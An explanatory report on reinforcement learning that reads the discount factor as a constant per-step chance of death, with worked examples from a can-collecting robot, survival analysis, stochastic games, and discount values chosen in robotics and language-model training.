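# The discount factor as a constant chance of death at each step

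## Background: rewards over time, discounting and hazard rates

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Rewards arrive over time, and most methods give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. The discount factor, usually written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the weight falls. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. One common explanation for discounting is impatience. Another is that an agent that may die at any step should give distant rewards less weight because it may not be there to collect them. Under the second explanation, γ is an assumption about risk, and it affects how an agent treats accidents, breakdowns and disasters.

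Interpreting discounting as a constant chance of death at each step connects two fields that developed separately, the mathematics of sequential decisions and the statistics of lifetimes. An example with a small robot introduces both.

### A robot that collects cans

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, describes a robot that picks up empty soda cans in an office. To keep the example simple, its rechargeable battery has only two levels, high and low. At either level the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one. At the low level it can also go home and recharge. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can. Searching brings in more cans than waiting, but it drains the battery. If the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, and it receives a reward of −3.

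This is already a complete Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions made in sequence. Such a process has a set of states (here, the battery level), a set of actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and r(s,a) is the average reward for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. In the textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. For example, if old batteries run flat more often than new ones, the state has to include the battery's age.

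A policy, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy, and so is "always search".

### Why an endless sum needs discounting

The simplest way to score a policy is to add up its rewards over a run. This sum, called the return, works well for a task that ends, such as a game of chess. But the office robot's job has no natural end, and a robot that earns 1 at every step forever has an infinite return. A robot that earns 2 at every step also has an infinite return, so the sum cannot rank it above the first, even though it is clearly better.

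Discounting removes the problem. If R_t is the reward t steps ahead, the discounted return is

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Take γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at every step. The terms are 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 0.656 and so on. The first ten add up to about 6.5, the first twenty to about 8.8, and the whole endless series to exactly 10, which is 1/(1−γ). The robot that earns 2 per step scores 20, and the ranking is back. The sum stays finite whenever γ is below 1 and the rewards have some upper and lower limit. (Sutton and Barto call γ the "discount rate"; "discount factor" is the more usual name.)

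The weight given to future rewards depends heavily on γ. A reward fifty steps ahead counts for about half a percent of its face value when γ = 0.9, and about 60 percent when γ = 0.99.

Chance affects every run, so one compares policies by their average. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected return for an agent that starts in s and follows the policy from then on. Values of neighbouring states hang together through the Bellman equation. For a policy that picks one definite action a in each state, it reads

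V(s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all the states s′ in which the agent might land. In words: the value of being here is the reward of this step, plus the discounted average value of wherever the agent lands. There is one such equation per state, and solving them together gives all the values at once.

With some invented numbers, the robot shows how this works. Suppose a successful search brings in 2 cans and leaves a high battery high with probability 0.8. From a low battery, a search succeeds with probability 0.6 and leaves the battery low; otherwise the battery runs flat, the robot finds nothing, and the rescuers charge it back to high. Let γ be 0.9. For the policy that recharges when low, the equations are

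V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.8 V(high) + 0.2 V(low)]
V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(high),

and their solution is about 16.9 for high and 15.3 for low. The policy that always searches comes out at 14.4 and 11.3, so caution pays. But raise the 0.6 to 0.9 and the order flips: always searching is now worth 17.6 from a high battery, against 16.9 for recharging. A rescue costs only three cans and a lost step, and at that price an occasional flat battery is worth the risk.

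### Hazard and survival

We now add a third state, "broken", which the robot can enter but never leave. This is called an absorbing state. Sutton and Barto use one to represent the end of a task. A run that gives rewards of 1, 1, 1 and then stops has the same sum as a run that gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and so on for ever, so a single formula covers runs that end and runs that do not. They define their absorbing state to have zero reward, which is an extra assumption, because a state with a reward of −5 at every step could also be absorbing.

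In this report, death is the event after which the agent takes no more actions and receives no more reward. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until some event, can be used to model when death occurs. Chen (2024), in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes*, traces the subject back to the life tables of the seventeenth century. In 1693 Edmond Halley used a life table from what is now Wrocław to calculate the probability of dying within the next year, and priced annuities with the result. An annuity is a stream of payments, or rewards, that stops when its holder dies. Chen stresses that the event need not be a literal death; the same methods apply to a customer who cancels a subscription.

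The hazard, h, is the probability of dying at the current step, given survival so far. Suppose the robot has a hazard of 0.1 at every step. Seen from the start, its probability of dying at the first step is 0.1, at the second 0.09 and at the third 0.081. These probabilities fall because the robot may already be dead by then, but the hazard stays at 0.1.

To be alive after t steps, the robot must come through every one of them. The survival probability is therefore a product, which *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis* (2023) gives in the form

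P(alive after t steps) = (1−h₁)(1−h₂)…(1−h_t).

The hazards need not be equal. A robot that wears out quickly might face 0.05, then 0.10, then 0.20, and its chance of getting through all three steps is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 68 percent. If the hazard is the same at every step, the product shrinks to

P(alive after t steps) = (1−h)^t.

If the robot receives its reward at each step before facing the risk of death, it gets the first reward for certain, the second with probability 1−h, the third with probability (1−h)², and so on. Its length of life T, measured as the number of rewards it receives before death, therefore has mean 1 + (1−h) + (1−h)² + … = 1/h. With a hazard of 0.1, the robot receives ten rewards on average.

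Other conventions shift this number by one. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives a mean lifetime of 19 periods for a discount factor of 0.95, where 1/h gives 20. Both are right because the paper counts periods from zero, which means a lifetime of 19 contains 20 payoffs.

Under a constant hazard, the robot does not age. If it has survived a thousand steps, it can still expect ten more rewards, the same as a new robot. This also holds in continuous time, where the hazard is a rate per hour or per year and, for a constant rate λ, the probability of surviving to time t is e^(−λt). Unlike h, which is a probability per step, λ can be larger than 1.

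### Death, failure and catastrophe

These three words refer to different events, although people use them interchangeably in ordinary speech. Substituting one for another makes the mathematics wrong. Death affects only the agent, which stops acting and receiving rewards.

A failure is some specified thing going wrong, and many failures leave the agent in working order. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. It calls the return to correct service "service restoration" and the period in between an outage. Even a system that has stopped delivering any service may need only a reboot. The can-collecting robot's flat battery fits this pattern well. So does another example from Sutton and Barto, in which an agent pushes a cart back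 and forth to keep a hinged pole upright. They call it a failure when the pole falls, but the pole is then returned to vertical and the task continues.

The size of the loss determines whether a failure is a catastrophe. Avižienis and colleagues rank failures by severity between two extremes. The harm from a minor failure is about as large as the benefit of correct service, while the harm from a catastrophic one is orders of magnitude larger, or too large to compare with that benefit.

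Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, take the measure from the designer's side. Their first reference point is the baseline value, V_base: what the designer would get if nobody deployed the agent at all. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the designer below that line, but hardly in a catastrophe. So they add a second and usually much lower point, the orthogonal value, V_orth, which is the worth of a course of events unrelated to anything the designer prefers. Their illustration comes from the building game Minecraft, where the baseline is a city that a human player has spent a long time improving and the orthogonal case might be a world of blocks placed at random. A performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

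V ≤ V_base − η(V_base − V_orth).

At η = 1 the agent has undone all the benefit of what people had built. In a small grid example, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so any value at or below 3.9 is catastrophic to degree one half. Strictly speaking, the definition applies to the expected performance of an agent's design, before anyone runs it. A single event is a catastrophe if it is a failure with very large losses, whether or not the agent dies in it.

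Death and catastrophe can each occur without the other. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a humanoid robot with an untrained network for a brain, which falls over and lies there. The paper treats this as useless but benign. If nobody picks the robot up, its fall is also a death, but not a catastrophe. The danger the paper describes comes from extraordinary competence, for instance in a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Such an agent could cause enormous harm and go on collecting reward afterwards.

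A death can also occur only in the model. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training method that, when calculating reward, treats each constraint violation as lowering the probability that the run continues. The paper distinguishes this kind of ending from physical failure, and the machine may still be working perfectly.

### Two readings of one formula

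The discount factor gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γ^t. With a constant hazard h, the robot is still alive t steps ahead with probability (1−h)^t, which equals the discount weight when γ = 1−h. The expected total reward is also the same. An immortal robot that earns 1 per step has a discounted return of 10 at γ = 0.9, and a mortal robot with h = 0.1 earns an average of 10 before it dies, with no discounting.

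*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) argues that γ is better understood as the probability of surviving each step, because the usual explanation, that γ keeps an infinite sum finite, gives no insight into what γ means. *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) interprets discounting as either a shrinking weight on future costs or a small chance at each step that the agent quits or is killed. The two interpretations lead to the same model in a standard Markov decision process, but they take different forms in the paper's framework, which builds randomness into the choice of route.

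The match between discounting and a constant chance of death therefore depends on more than the formula. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points to one likely weak spot, which is that γ is a single number for all states and actions, while the risk of termination may vary with both. This leaves the question of when γ^t can be read as (1−h)^t, the probability of surviving t steps, and a discounting agent treated as a mortal one.

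## The equivalence between discounting and a constant chance of death

Suppose a robot that cannot die collects rewards of 4, 0 and 10 in its first three steps and nothing after that. With γ = 0.9, its discounted return is 4 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 12.1. Now suppose the rewards are not discounted, but the robot has a hazard of 0.1, meaning a 0.1 chance of dying after each step. It dies right after the first reward with probability 0.1 and right after the second with probability 0.09. In both cases its total reward is 4. With probability 0.81 it collects all three rewards, for a total of 14. Its expected total is therefore 0.19 × 4 + 0.81 × 14 = 12.1, the same as the discounted return.

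The equivalence also holds for any stream of rewards that stays within fixed limits, random or not, as long as the chance of death doesn't depend on what the robot is doing.

### The theorem and its proof

Let R_t be the reward t steps ahead for an agent that never dies, and let T be the number of rewards that a mortal agent receives before death. The theorem assumes that

- P(T > t) = γ^t for every t, with γ below 1;
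- T is independent of the trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of states, actions and rewards;
- every reward lies between −M and M, for some fixed number M.

Then

E[R₀ + R₁ + … + R_{T−1}] = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …].

On the left is a plain sum that stops at death, and on the right an endless discounted one. The left side is awkward because the number of terms is random. To get around this, write 1{T > t} for a switch that equals 1 if the agent lives to receive reward R_t and 0 if it does not. The sum up to death is then an endless sum in which death turns all the later terms to zero:

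R₀ + R₁ + … + R_{T−1} = Σ 1{T > t} R_t,

where t runs from 0 to infinity. Taking expectations gives

E[Σ 1{T > t} R_t] = Σ E[1{T > t} R_t]
= Σ P(T > t) E[R_t]
= Σ γ^t E[R_t]
= E[Σ γ^t R_t].

The second line uses independence, which makes the expectation of the product equal to the product of the expectations. The third line substitutes the survival probability. The first and last lines swap an expectation with an infinite sum, which is valid if the expected absolute values of the terms have a finite sum. Because rewards are at most M in absolute value, that sum is at most M + γM + γ²M + … = M/(1−γ).

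This step can fail when rewards grow without limit. Let γ = 0.5 and let the rewards be 1, −2/2, 4/3, −8/4, 16/5 and so on. The discounted sum is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which converges to about 0.69. But the mortal agent's total has no average. If the agent lives a long time, its total is a large gain after an odd number of steps and a large loss after an even number. Weighted by probability, the gains and the losses each add up to infinity.

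*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* credits the result to Proposition 5.3.1 of Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes. *The Expected Discounted Sum Return Function*, from Mansour's 1999 lecture notes, gives a version that starts from the possible lengths of a life. A life of exactly n rewards has probability (1−γ)γ^(n−1). The reward t steps ahead counts in every life of more than t rewards, and those lives have total probability γ^t. Mansour assumes that rewards are bounded.

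The proof doesn't depend on how the agent picks its actions, so the equality holds for every policy, even one that remembers the whole past. The difference in value between any two policies is therefore the same under discounting as under a constant hazard. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, state the result as an equality for every policy, state and action. They suggest using it to train an agent with discounting in an environment where it can't die, so that its policy will suit one where it might.

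The paper's test environment, Pathworld, offers a single choice among several paths. Path i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. The hazard is unknown in the paper, but if it is known to be 0.1 per step, the first path is worth 0.9, the second 2 × 0.9⁴, or about 1.31, and the third 3 × 0.9⁹, or about 1.16. Longer paths are worth even less. An immortal agent that discounts at 0.9 and a mortal agent that does not discount will therefore both take the second path.

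(Fedus and colleagues measure danger by the continuous-time rate λ, so their link is γ = e^(−λ) instead of γ = 1−h. For γ = 0.9 the rate is about 0.105 and the probability per step is 0.1. For γ = 0.5 the two are 0.69 and 0.5, so it matters which one an author means by "hazard".)

### Death as an extra state

The theorem treats the time of death as drawn before the run begins and kept secret. One can also build death into the Markov decision process itself by multiplying every transition probability by γ. The probabilities out of each state then add up to γ, and the remaining 1−γ goes to a new absorbing state, "dead", where the reward is always zero. Mansour compares this state to a black hole.

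Without any discounting, the Bellman equation of the new process is

V(s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) + (1−γ) V(dead).

Since V(dead) is zero, the last term drops out, leaving exactly the discounted Bellman equation of the original process. For γ below 1, these equations have only one solution. Suppose there were two, and let D be the largest gap between them in any state. Putting both into the right-hand side shows that the gap is at most γD, so D must be zero. The two processes therefore give every state the same value. The argument also works for the best policy, with a maximum over actions in both Bellman equations.

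The value V(dead) = 0 has to come from the definition of the state, because any number satisfies the state's undiscounted Bellman equation, V(dead) = 0 + V(dead).

The can-collecting robot has only two living states, so we can calculate its return both ways. We assume it recharges when its battery is low, and use the same numbers as before: 2 cans per search, and a 0.8 chance that a high battery stays high. We first consider the immortal robot, starting with a high battery. Its chance of having a high battery at successive steps is 1, 0.8, 0.84, 0.832 and so on, so its average rewards are 2, 1.6, 1.68, 1.664 and so on. With the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, the discounted return begins 2 + 1.44 + 1.36 + 1.21, and the full series sums to 16.95.

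For the mortal robot, the probabilities from a high battery are 0.72 for high, 0.18 for low and 0.1 for dead. From a low battery they are 0.9 for high and 0.1 for dead. There is no discounting now, so the only thing to work out is how many searches the robot makes before it dies. Call the average number N. The robot makes one search at once. After that it is back at a high battery directly with probability 0.72, or by way of the charger with probability 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.162. So

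N = 1 + 0.882 N,

which gives N = 8.47. At 2 cans a search, that is 16.95 cans. The robot also spends 0.18 × 8.47 = 1.53 steps recharging, and the two kinds of step together make 10, the mean lifetime at a hazard of 0.1.

### What the equivalence needs

The equivalence requires the chance of death to be the same in every state. Suppose a robot enters one of two corridors with equal probability. One is safe and has 10 cans at the end. The other kills the robot with probability 0.2 and has nothing at the end. The average chance of survival is 0.9 and the average number of cans at the end is 5, so discounting at 0.9 gives 4.5. But the robot actually collects 5 cans on average, because it risks death only in the corridor with no cans. If the cans were in the dangerous corridor instead, it would collect 4 on average, but discounting would still give 4.5.

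The chance of death also has to be the same for every action. If two actions give the same reward and lead to the same states, a discounting agent is indifferent between them, even if one is twice as likely to kill it.

The equivalence also requires the hazard to be the same at every step. For the robot that wears out, with hazards of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the survival probabilities are not powers of a single number. The first is 0.95 and the second is 0.855, but 0.95² is about 0.90. Most of the proof still holds with P(T > t) in place of γ^t, but the weights are no longer those of ordinary discounting. A fixed lifetime of ten steps also breaks the equivalence. It has the same mean as a lifetime with a constant hazard of 0.1, but a reward five steps ahead keeps its full value instead of 59 percent, and a reward twenty steps ahead is worth nothing instead of 12 percent.

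A constant hazard is the only kind under which the robot does not age. Not ageing means that P(T > s+t) = P(T > s) × P(T > t). Applying this one step at a time gives P(T > t) as the t-th power of P(T > 1). *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) uses the continuous-time version of this fact. With any other survival function, the value of a state and the best action both depend on how much time has passed.

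Discounting is also non-geometric when the hazard is constant but unknown. Following Sozou (1998), Fedus and colleagues show that if the belief about the hazard rate λ is an exponential distribution with mean k, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1+kt), which eventually falls more slowly than any γ^t. Schultheis and colleagues explain that the expected hazard falls with each step survived, because survival is evidence that the hazard is low.

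A constant hazard alone does not guarantee independence. If half of the searches that would have drained the battery destroy the robot instead, then from a high battery it stays high with probability 0.8, goes to low with probability 0.1 and dies with probability 0.1. If recharging also kills it with probability 0.1, the hazard is 0.1 in both states, but the policy is worth 18.2 cans, compared with 16.9 in the discounted model. The policy is worth more because, from a high battery, death now ends only runs that were about to lose a step at the charger.

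The discounted model can be fixed by using transition probabilities conditional on the robot's survival. Of the searches the robot survives, eight out of nine leave the battery high, and with 8/9 in place of 0.8 the discounted model also gives 18.2. Gimbert and Zielonka's *Perfect Information Stochastic Priority Games* includes this condition in its definition of a game that can stop, in which the probability of moving to a state is conditional on the game's not having stopped. Someone who estimates P from the logs of working robots may get these conditional probabilities without noticing, but a simulator in which robots never break probably won't give them.

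Independence also fails if the agent knows in advance when it will die. A robot that knew it was on its last step would never spend that step recharging, so its actions would depend on the time of death, T.

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* gives engine failure in bad weather and a person shutting down a robot as examples of deaths outside the agent's control. The weather is a fair example of this condition, at least for an agent that cannot choose when to go out. The shutdown is more doubtful, since people often switch a robot off because of what it has just done.

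The equivalence requires the reward to be zero after death. A penalty at the moment of death, or a loss that continues after it, adds a term that is not in the discounted sum.

The theorem covers only averages. The immortal robot with rewards of 4, 0 and 10 has a discounted return of 12.1 every time, while the mortal one gets either 4 or 14. Fedus and colleagues therefore confine the argument to a risk-neutral agent, one that maximizes the expected total regardless of how widely the outcomes spread around it.

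### Whether the last reward counts

So far, the agent has received each step's reward before facing the risk of death. An author can just as well put death first, so that an agent that dies at a step loses that step's reward. The agent then gets the first reward with probability γ, the second with probability γ², and so on. Each term gains a factor of γ, so the whole sum is multiplied by γ. For the robot, this gives 15.25 cans instead of 16.95. The change doesn't affect comparisons between policies, because it multiplies every policy's value by the same factor.

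When hazards differ, the order of reward and possible death can change the decision. Suppose an agent has one choice left and nothing to gain afterwards. It can take a reward of 10 with a hazard of 0.5, or a reward of 6 with no hazard. If the reward comes first, the risky option is better, by 10 to 6. If possible death comes first, the risky option is worth only 5 on average, so the safe option is better. A modeler therefore has to specify the order of events when hazards vary, but can leave it open when γ is constant.

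### A sum of rewards and a single final reward

Some formulas for discounted payoffs have an extra factor of 1−γ in front. One way to arrive at it is to suppose that the agent receives a single reward in its whole life, the one belonging to the step at which it dies. The probability of dying exactly t steps ahead is γ^t(1−γ), so the expected payoff is

(1−γ) × E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …].

The weights now add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of rewards rather than the sum in the theorem. At γ = 0.9, a robot that earns 1 at every step has an expected sum of 10, but its last reward is 1. The can-collecting robot's expected last reward is 1.69, close to the 1.67 cans per step that an immortal robot would average in the long run.

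When one of Gimbert and Zielonka's stopping games ends, one player receives a payoff from the other that depends only on the state where the game ended. These games therefore have several absorbing states rather than a single black hole, and each preserves the payoff of the state where play stopped.

Under a constant hazard, the factor 1−γ is the same for all policies, so both objectives rank the policies alike. Under varying hazards, they can rank them differently, because the factor becomes the hazard of the state in which the reward arises. A reward in a perfectly safe state then adds nothing to the final-payment objective, since the agent never dies there. The factor does not prove that an author has a single final payment in mind. *Discounting infinite games but how and why?* (Gimbert and Zielonka, 2004) also multiplies the ordinary discounted sum by it, to keep the payoff from growing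 without limit as γ approaches 1.

### Stopping probabilities in Shapley's games

Processes that may stop at any step have been studied mathematically since at least 1953, when *Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced games in which two players choose actions at the same time, one pays the other, and their joint choice sets the probabilities of the next state. Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, dates the theory of stochastic games to that paper. In Vrieze's account, Shapley's games have a positive probability of stopping in every state, whichever actions the players choose, and discounted games are a special case.

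*Shapley's Stochastic Games* (Kalogiannis, 2021), a set of student notes, keeps much of Shapley's 1953 notation. The symbol for the stopping probability has one index for the state and one for each player's action. So already in 1953, this probability could depend on the state and the actions, and setting it to 1−γ everywhere gives a constant discount factor γ.

Shapley's proofs require only that none of them be zero. With a finite number of states and actions, one of the stopping probabilities is the smallest; call it s. If no single payoff is larger than M, the expected total is at most

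M + (1−s)M + (1−s)²M + … = M/s,

which is the bound M/(1−γ) from the theorem with s in place of 1−γ. The smallest stopping probability also does the work of discounting in the proof that each game has a definite value. One starts from any guess at the values of the states and improves it again and again with a version of the Bellman equation. Each round shrinks the largest error to at most 1−s times its previous size. If the stopping probabilities range from 0.01 to 0.5, this converges at least as fast as it would in a game with a constant γ of 0.99.

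*On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* notes that a two-player game that never stops becomes a Markov decision process when one player is a dummy with no influence. Making one player a dummy in Shapley's games likewise gives a Markov decision process, but with a controllable hazard.

In Gimbert and Zielonka's 2004 description of Shapley's model, the stopping probability depends only on the state, and the formula leaves out the reward of the step at which the game stops. Kalogiannis counts that reward in full, and both he and Vrieze let the stopping probability depend on the actions too, so the 2004 version is probably a simplification. Gimbert and Zielonka also report that later papers and textbooks treated the many different discount factors as an unnecessary complication and used one constant instead. This doesn't weaken the proof that a game has a value, because the proof also works with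 unequal hazards. But to let an action affect the chance of death, a modeller now has to add either a transition to a dead state or a discount factor that varies with state and action.

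## Chosen discount factors and measured failure rates

Any constant γ below 1 corresponds to an average life of 1/(1−γ) steps, which can be converted to seconds or years if we know how often the agent acts. In *Motion Retargeting with Spatiotemporal Preferences for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation*, Shi, Du and colleagues (2026) train a simulated humanoid robot to pick up and carry objects. They use γ = 0.99, and the robot chooses an action 50 times a second, so its implied average life is 100 steps, or 2 seconds.

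Two seconds is far too short to be an estimate of how long a robot will last, and it is even shorter than the task. In Shi and colleagues' test on a real robot, the motion the robot had to follow was still going at step 424, about 8.5 seconds in. With a hazard of 0.01 per step, only 1.4 percent of robots would get that far.

Other recent humanoid projects use similar values. *Mind Your Steps* (2026), on accurate foot placement, uses γ = 0.995, or a mean life of 200 steps. *ADAPT* (2026) uses 0.985 in one stage of training and 0.99 in a later one, or mean lives of 67 and 100 steps. A new stage of training seems an unlikely reason for the robot's life expectancy to rise by half. In the later stage, the simulation also ends a run after a forbidden contact and subtracts a penalty. If γ stood for the same accidents, the training would count them twice.

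*Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (Asai, Noda and Morimoto, 2025) reports both a discount factor and a failure rate for a simulated one-legged robot trained to move over uneven ground. The robot's controllers act between 3 and 20 times a second. Asai, Noda and Morimoto set γ = 1 − Δt/τ, where Δt is the length of a step and τ is 2 seconds, a value they chose after preliminary experiments, so the implied mean life is 2 seconds at every control rate. At 10 actions a second, γ is 0.95, and a robot with a 0.05 chance of falling at each step would stay up for 20 seconds about once in 28,500 tries. With normal sensing, the trained robots stayed up that long in 96 to 100 percent of tries, depending on how the leg was controlled.

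Calculating a discount factor from a lifetime gives a very different value. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* considers an industrial process whose controller acts once an hour and which has a 70 percent chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is 175,200 hours, so γ^175,200 = 0.7, which gives γ = 0.999997964. The chance of failure is about 2 in a million per hour, and the mean life is 56 years. If that chance stays constant, the process has a 17 percent chance of lasting a century, which is probably too high for machinery that wears out. The chapter describes discounting as only a coarse model of a finite lifetime.

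The chapter concludes that values of γ very close to 1 make sense in engineering, but its worked example, a simple energy store, uses 0.99. If the store also made hourly decisions, that value would imply a mean life of about four days.

### Discount factors in language-model training

Language models are usually trained with γ = 1, which corresponds to an infinite life. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds this value in nearly all training frameworks, and *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (Gong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) calls it common practice. Discounting is unnecessary because every answer ends after a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words), so the sum of rewards is already finite. Often there is only one reward, given at the end for a correct answer.

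With γ below 1, a correct answer is worth less the longer it is. *ProCredit* (2026) calls this a "length tax" and measures its effect on models that work through a task over many turns. Raising γ from 0.95 to 1 improved task completion by about 3, 10 and 13 points for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. With γ at 0.95, the two smaller models produced runs 9 and 20 percent shorter than when trained with a standard method.

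In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) encourage shorter answers by multiplying the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of tokens the model uses for reasoning. This is also the probability of surviving K steps, so the model learns to answer as if it might die while reasoning. They choose γ by lowering it as far as they can without hurting accuracy on the training problems, rather than deriving it from a failure rate. They also exempt the final answer and the reward for correct formatting from the discount, although a real risk of death would apply to both.

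On a set of grade-school math problems, discounting cut one model's average answer from 218 tokens to 170, while its accuracy stayed at 91 percent. γ works well for shortening answers, but its value here reflects how much the designers dislike long answers rather than a measured failure rate.

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives each kind of reward its own γ. A low value worked best for the repetition penalty, and a higher one for the reward for correct answers. A single death rate could not produce both values, because death would end every kind of reward at the same step.

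### Stability and limited data

Discounting can also make learning more stable. Many methods learn the value of a state from the estimated value of the next state, so errors in one estimate spread to others. Each step back multiplies the error by γ, so it hardly shrinks when γ is near 1. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, notes that agents built on neural networks generally perform more stably with a lower γ, even if the task involves no discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) found that larger discount factors helped with long-range planning but made learning less stable.

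A low γ can also protect a learner from reading too much into a small amount of data. Statisticians call such protection regularization. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what it amounts to in temporal-difference learning, a method that moves the estimate V(s) towards r + γV(s′) after each observed step. Suppose the task calls for a discount factor γ_e and the learner uses a smaller γ. The size of each correction depends on the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). Multiplying this error by γ_e/γ gives

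(γ_e/γ) r + γ_e V(s′) − V(s) − 2λV(s), where λ = (γ_e − γ)/(2γ).

The first three terms are the error under the task's own discount factor with slightly larger rewards. The last term comes from a penalty of λ times the square of V(s), which pulls large estimates towards zero. So a learner that lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the same corrections as one that keeps 0.99, scales its rewards up by 10 percent, adds a penalty with λ = 0.05 and takes slightly smaller learning steps.

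Amit and colleagues tested lower discount factors (γ) on a thousand random grid problems. A lower γ gave better estimates of the true values when data were scarce, and it helped most when the data covered the states evenly.

Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, study agents that estimate transition probabilities from data and then plan with them. If the true discount factor is 0.99 and the planner uses 0.9, the planner behaves as if 1 in 11 transitions ended the run. But Rathnam and colleagues prove that the best policy is the same if those transitions lead to a random living state instead, as long as the odds of landing in each state don't depend on the agent's previous state or action. Such a jump adds the same constant to the value of every action, so it doesn't change which action is best. One therefore can't tell from the policy whether the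 extra discounting represents death or a random jump.

Replacing 1 transition in 11 with a random jump in effect adds one made-up observation for every ten real ones. An action with 1,000 observations gets 100 made-up ones, while an action with 10 gets only 1, even though the rarely observed action needs the most caution. Rathnam and colleagues mention mobile health, medicine and education as fields where planners use a reduced γ, or even a γ of zero, though a treatment planner with γ = 0 does not assume that every patient dies after one step.

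### Which discount factors can stand for survival

Mathematically, all these discount factors are equivalent to a constant chance of death at each step. A robot trained with γ = 0.99 at 50 actions a second gives an event ten seconds ahead only 0.7 percent of its full weight, just as it would if it expected a 1 percent chance of dying at each step. But to describe a real risk of death, γ has to come from a lifetime or a failure rate. It must also change with the control rate, so a controller that acts twice as often needs √γ in place of γ. Finally, it must apply to every reward and cover only deaths that the simulation leaves out.

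Of the examples above, only the industrial plant meets these conditions, and its failure rate is also assumed. Asai and colleagues adjust γ to the control rate, but γ would need the same adjustment if it represented only impatience.

Even for the plant, γ may include more than mortality. If β is the part of the discount unrelated to death, then γ = β(1−h). The plant's hazard is about 1.8 percent a year. If its owner also discounts future income at an interest rate of 5 percent, the interest lowers γ almost three times as much as the hazard does. It is impossible to separate the two from γ alone, so the hazard has to be measured separately.

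### Counting steps without a failure

Suppose a machine runs for n steps and never fails. If its hazard is h at every step, the probability of such a clean record is (1−h)^n. A high hazard makes a clean record unlikely, so we can reject every value of h for which this probability is below 5 percent. The largest value we cannot reject solves (1−h)^n = 0.05. For small h, ln(1−h) is close to −h, which gives

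h ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if no failure occurs in n steps, the 95 percent upper bound on the hazard is about 3/n, or 0.03 after 100 steps. The true hazard may be much lower, or even zero. One failure in n steps raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The mean life is 1/h, so showing that a machine lasts L steps on average requires 3L steps without a failure. For γ = 0.99 at 50 actions a second, that is six seconds. For the industrial plant, it is 168 years. A company with 168 identical plants could finish the test in one year, but it would learn only about the first year of a plant's life. If all the plants ran the same software, one bug could stop them all, so they would not count as 168 independent tests.

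When the one-legged robot took 10 actions a second, two of the six types of leg control each completed all 500 tries without a fall. By the rule, the risk of a fall for either type is below 0.6 percent per try. If the hazard is constant, the 500 tries count as 100,000 steps without a failure, so the hazard is at most 0.00003 per step and the mean life is at least 55 minutes. But no try lasted longer than 20 seconds, so a fault that takes a minute to develop would not have appeared.

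### Why an agent cannot learn its hazard from one life

The rule of three assumes that the observer would have recorded a failure if one had occurred. An agent looking back over its own life does not meet this assumption, because its memory never contains its own death, however dangerous its world is. It can count its survival as evidence of a low hazard without ever receiving the evidence that would correct that estimate.

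In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a version of this for AIXI, a theoretical agent too demanding for any computer to run. AIXI initially assigns some probability to every environment that a program could approximate, with more for simpler ones, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. In some environments, the probabilities of the possible next observations add up to less than 1, and Martin and colleagues treat the missing part as the probability of death.

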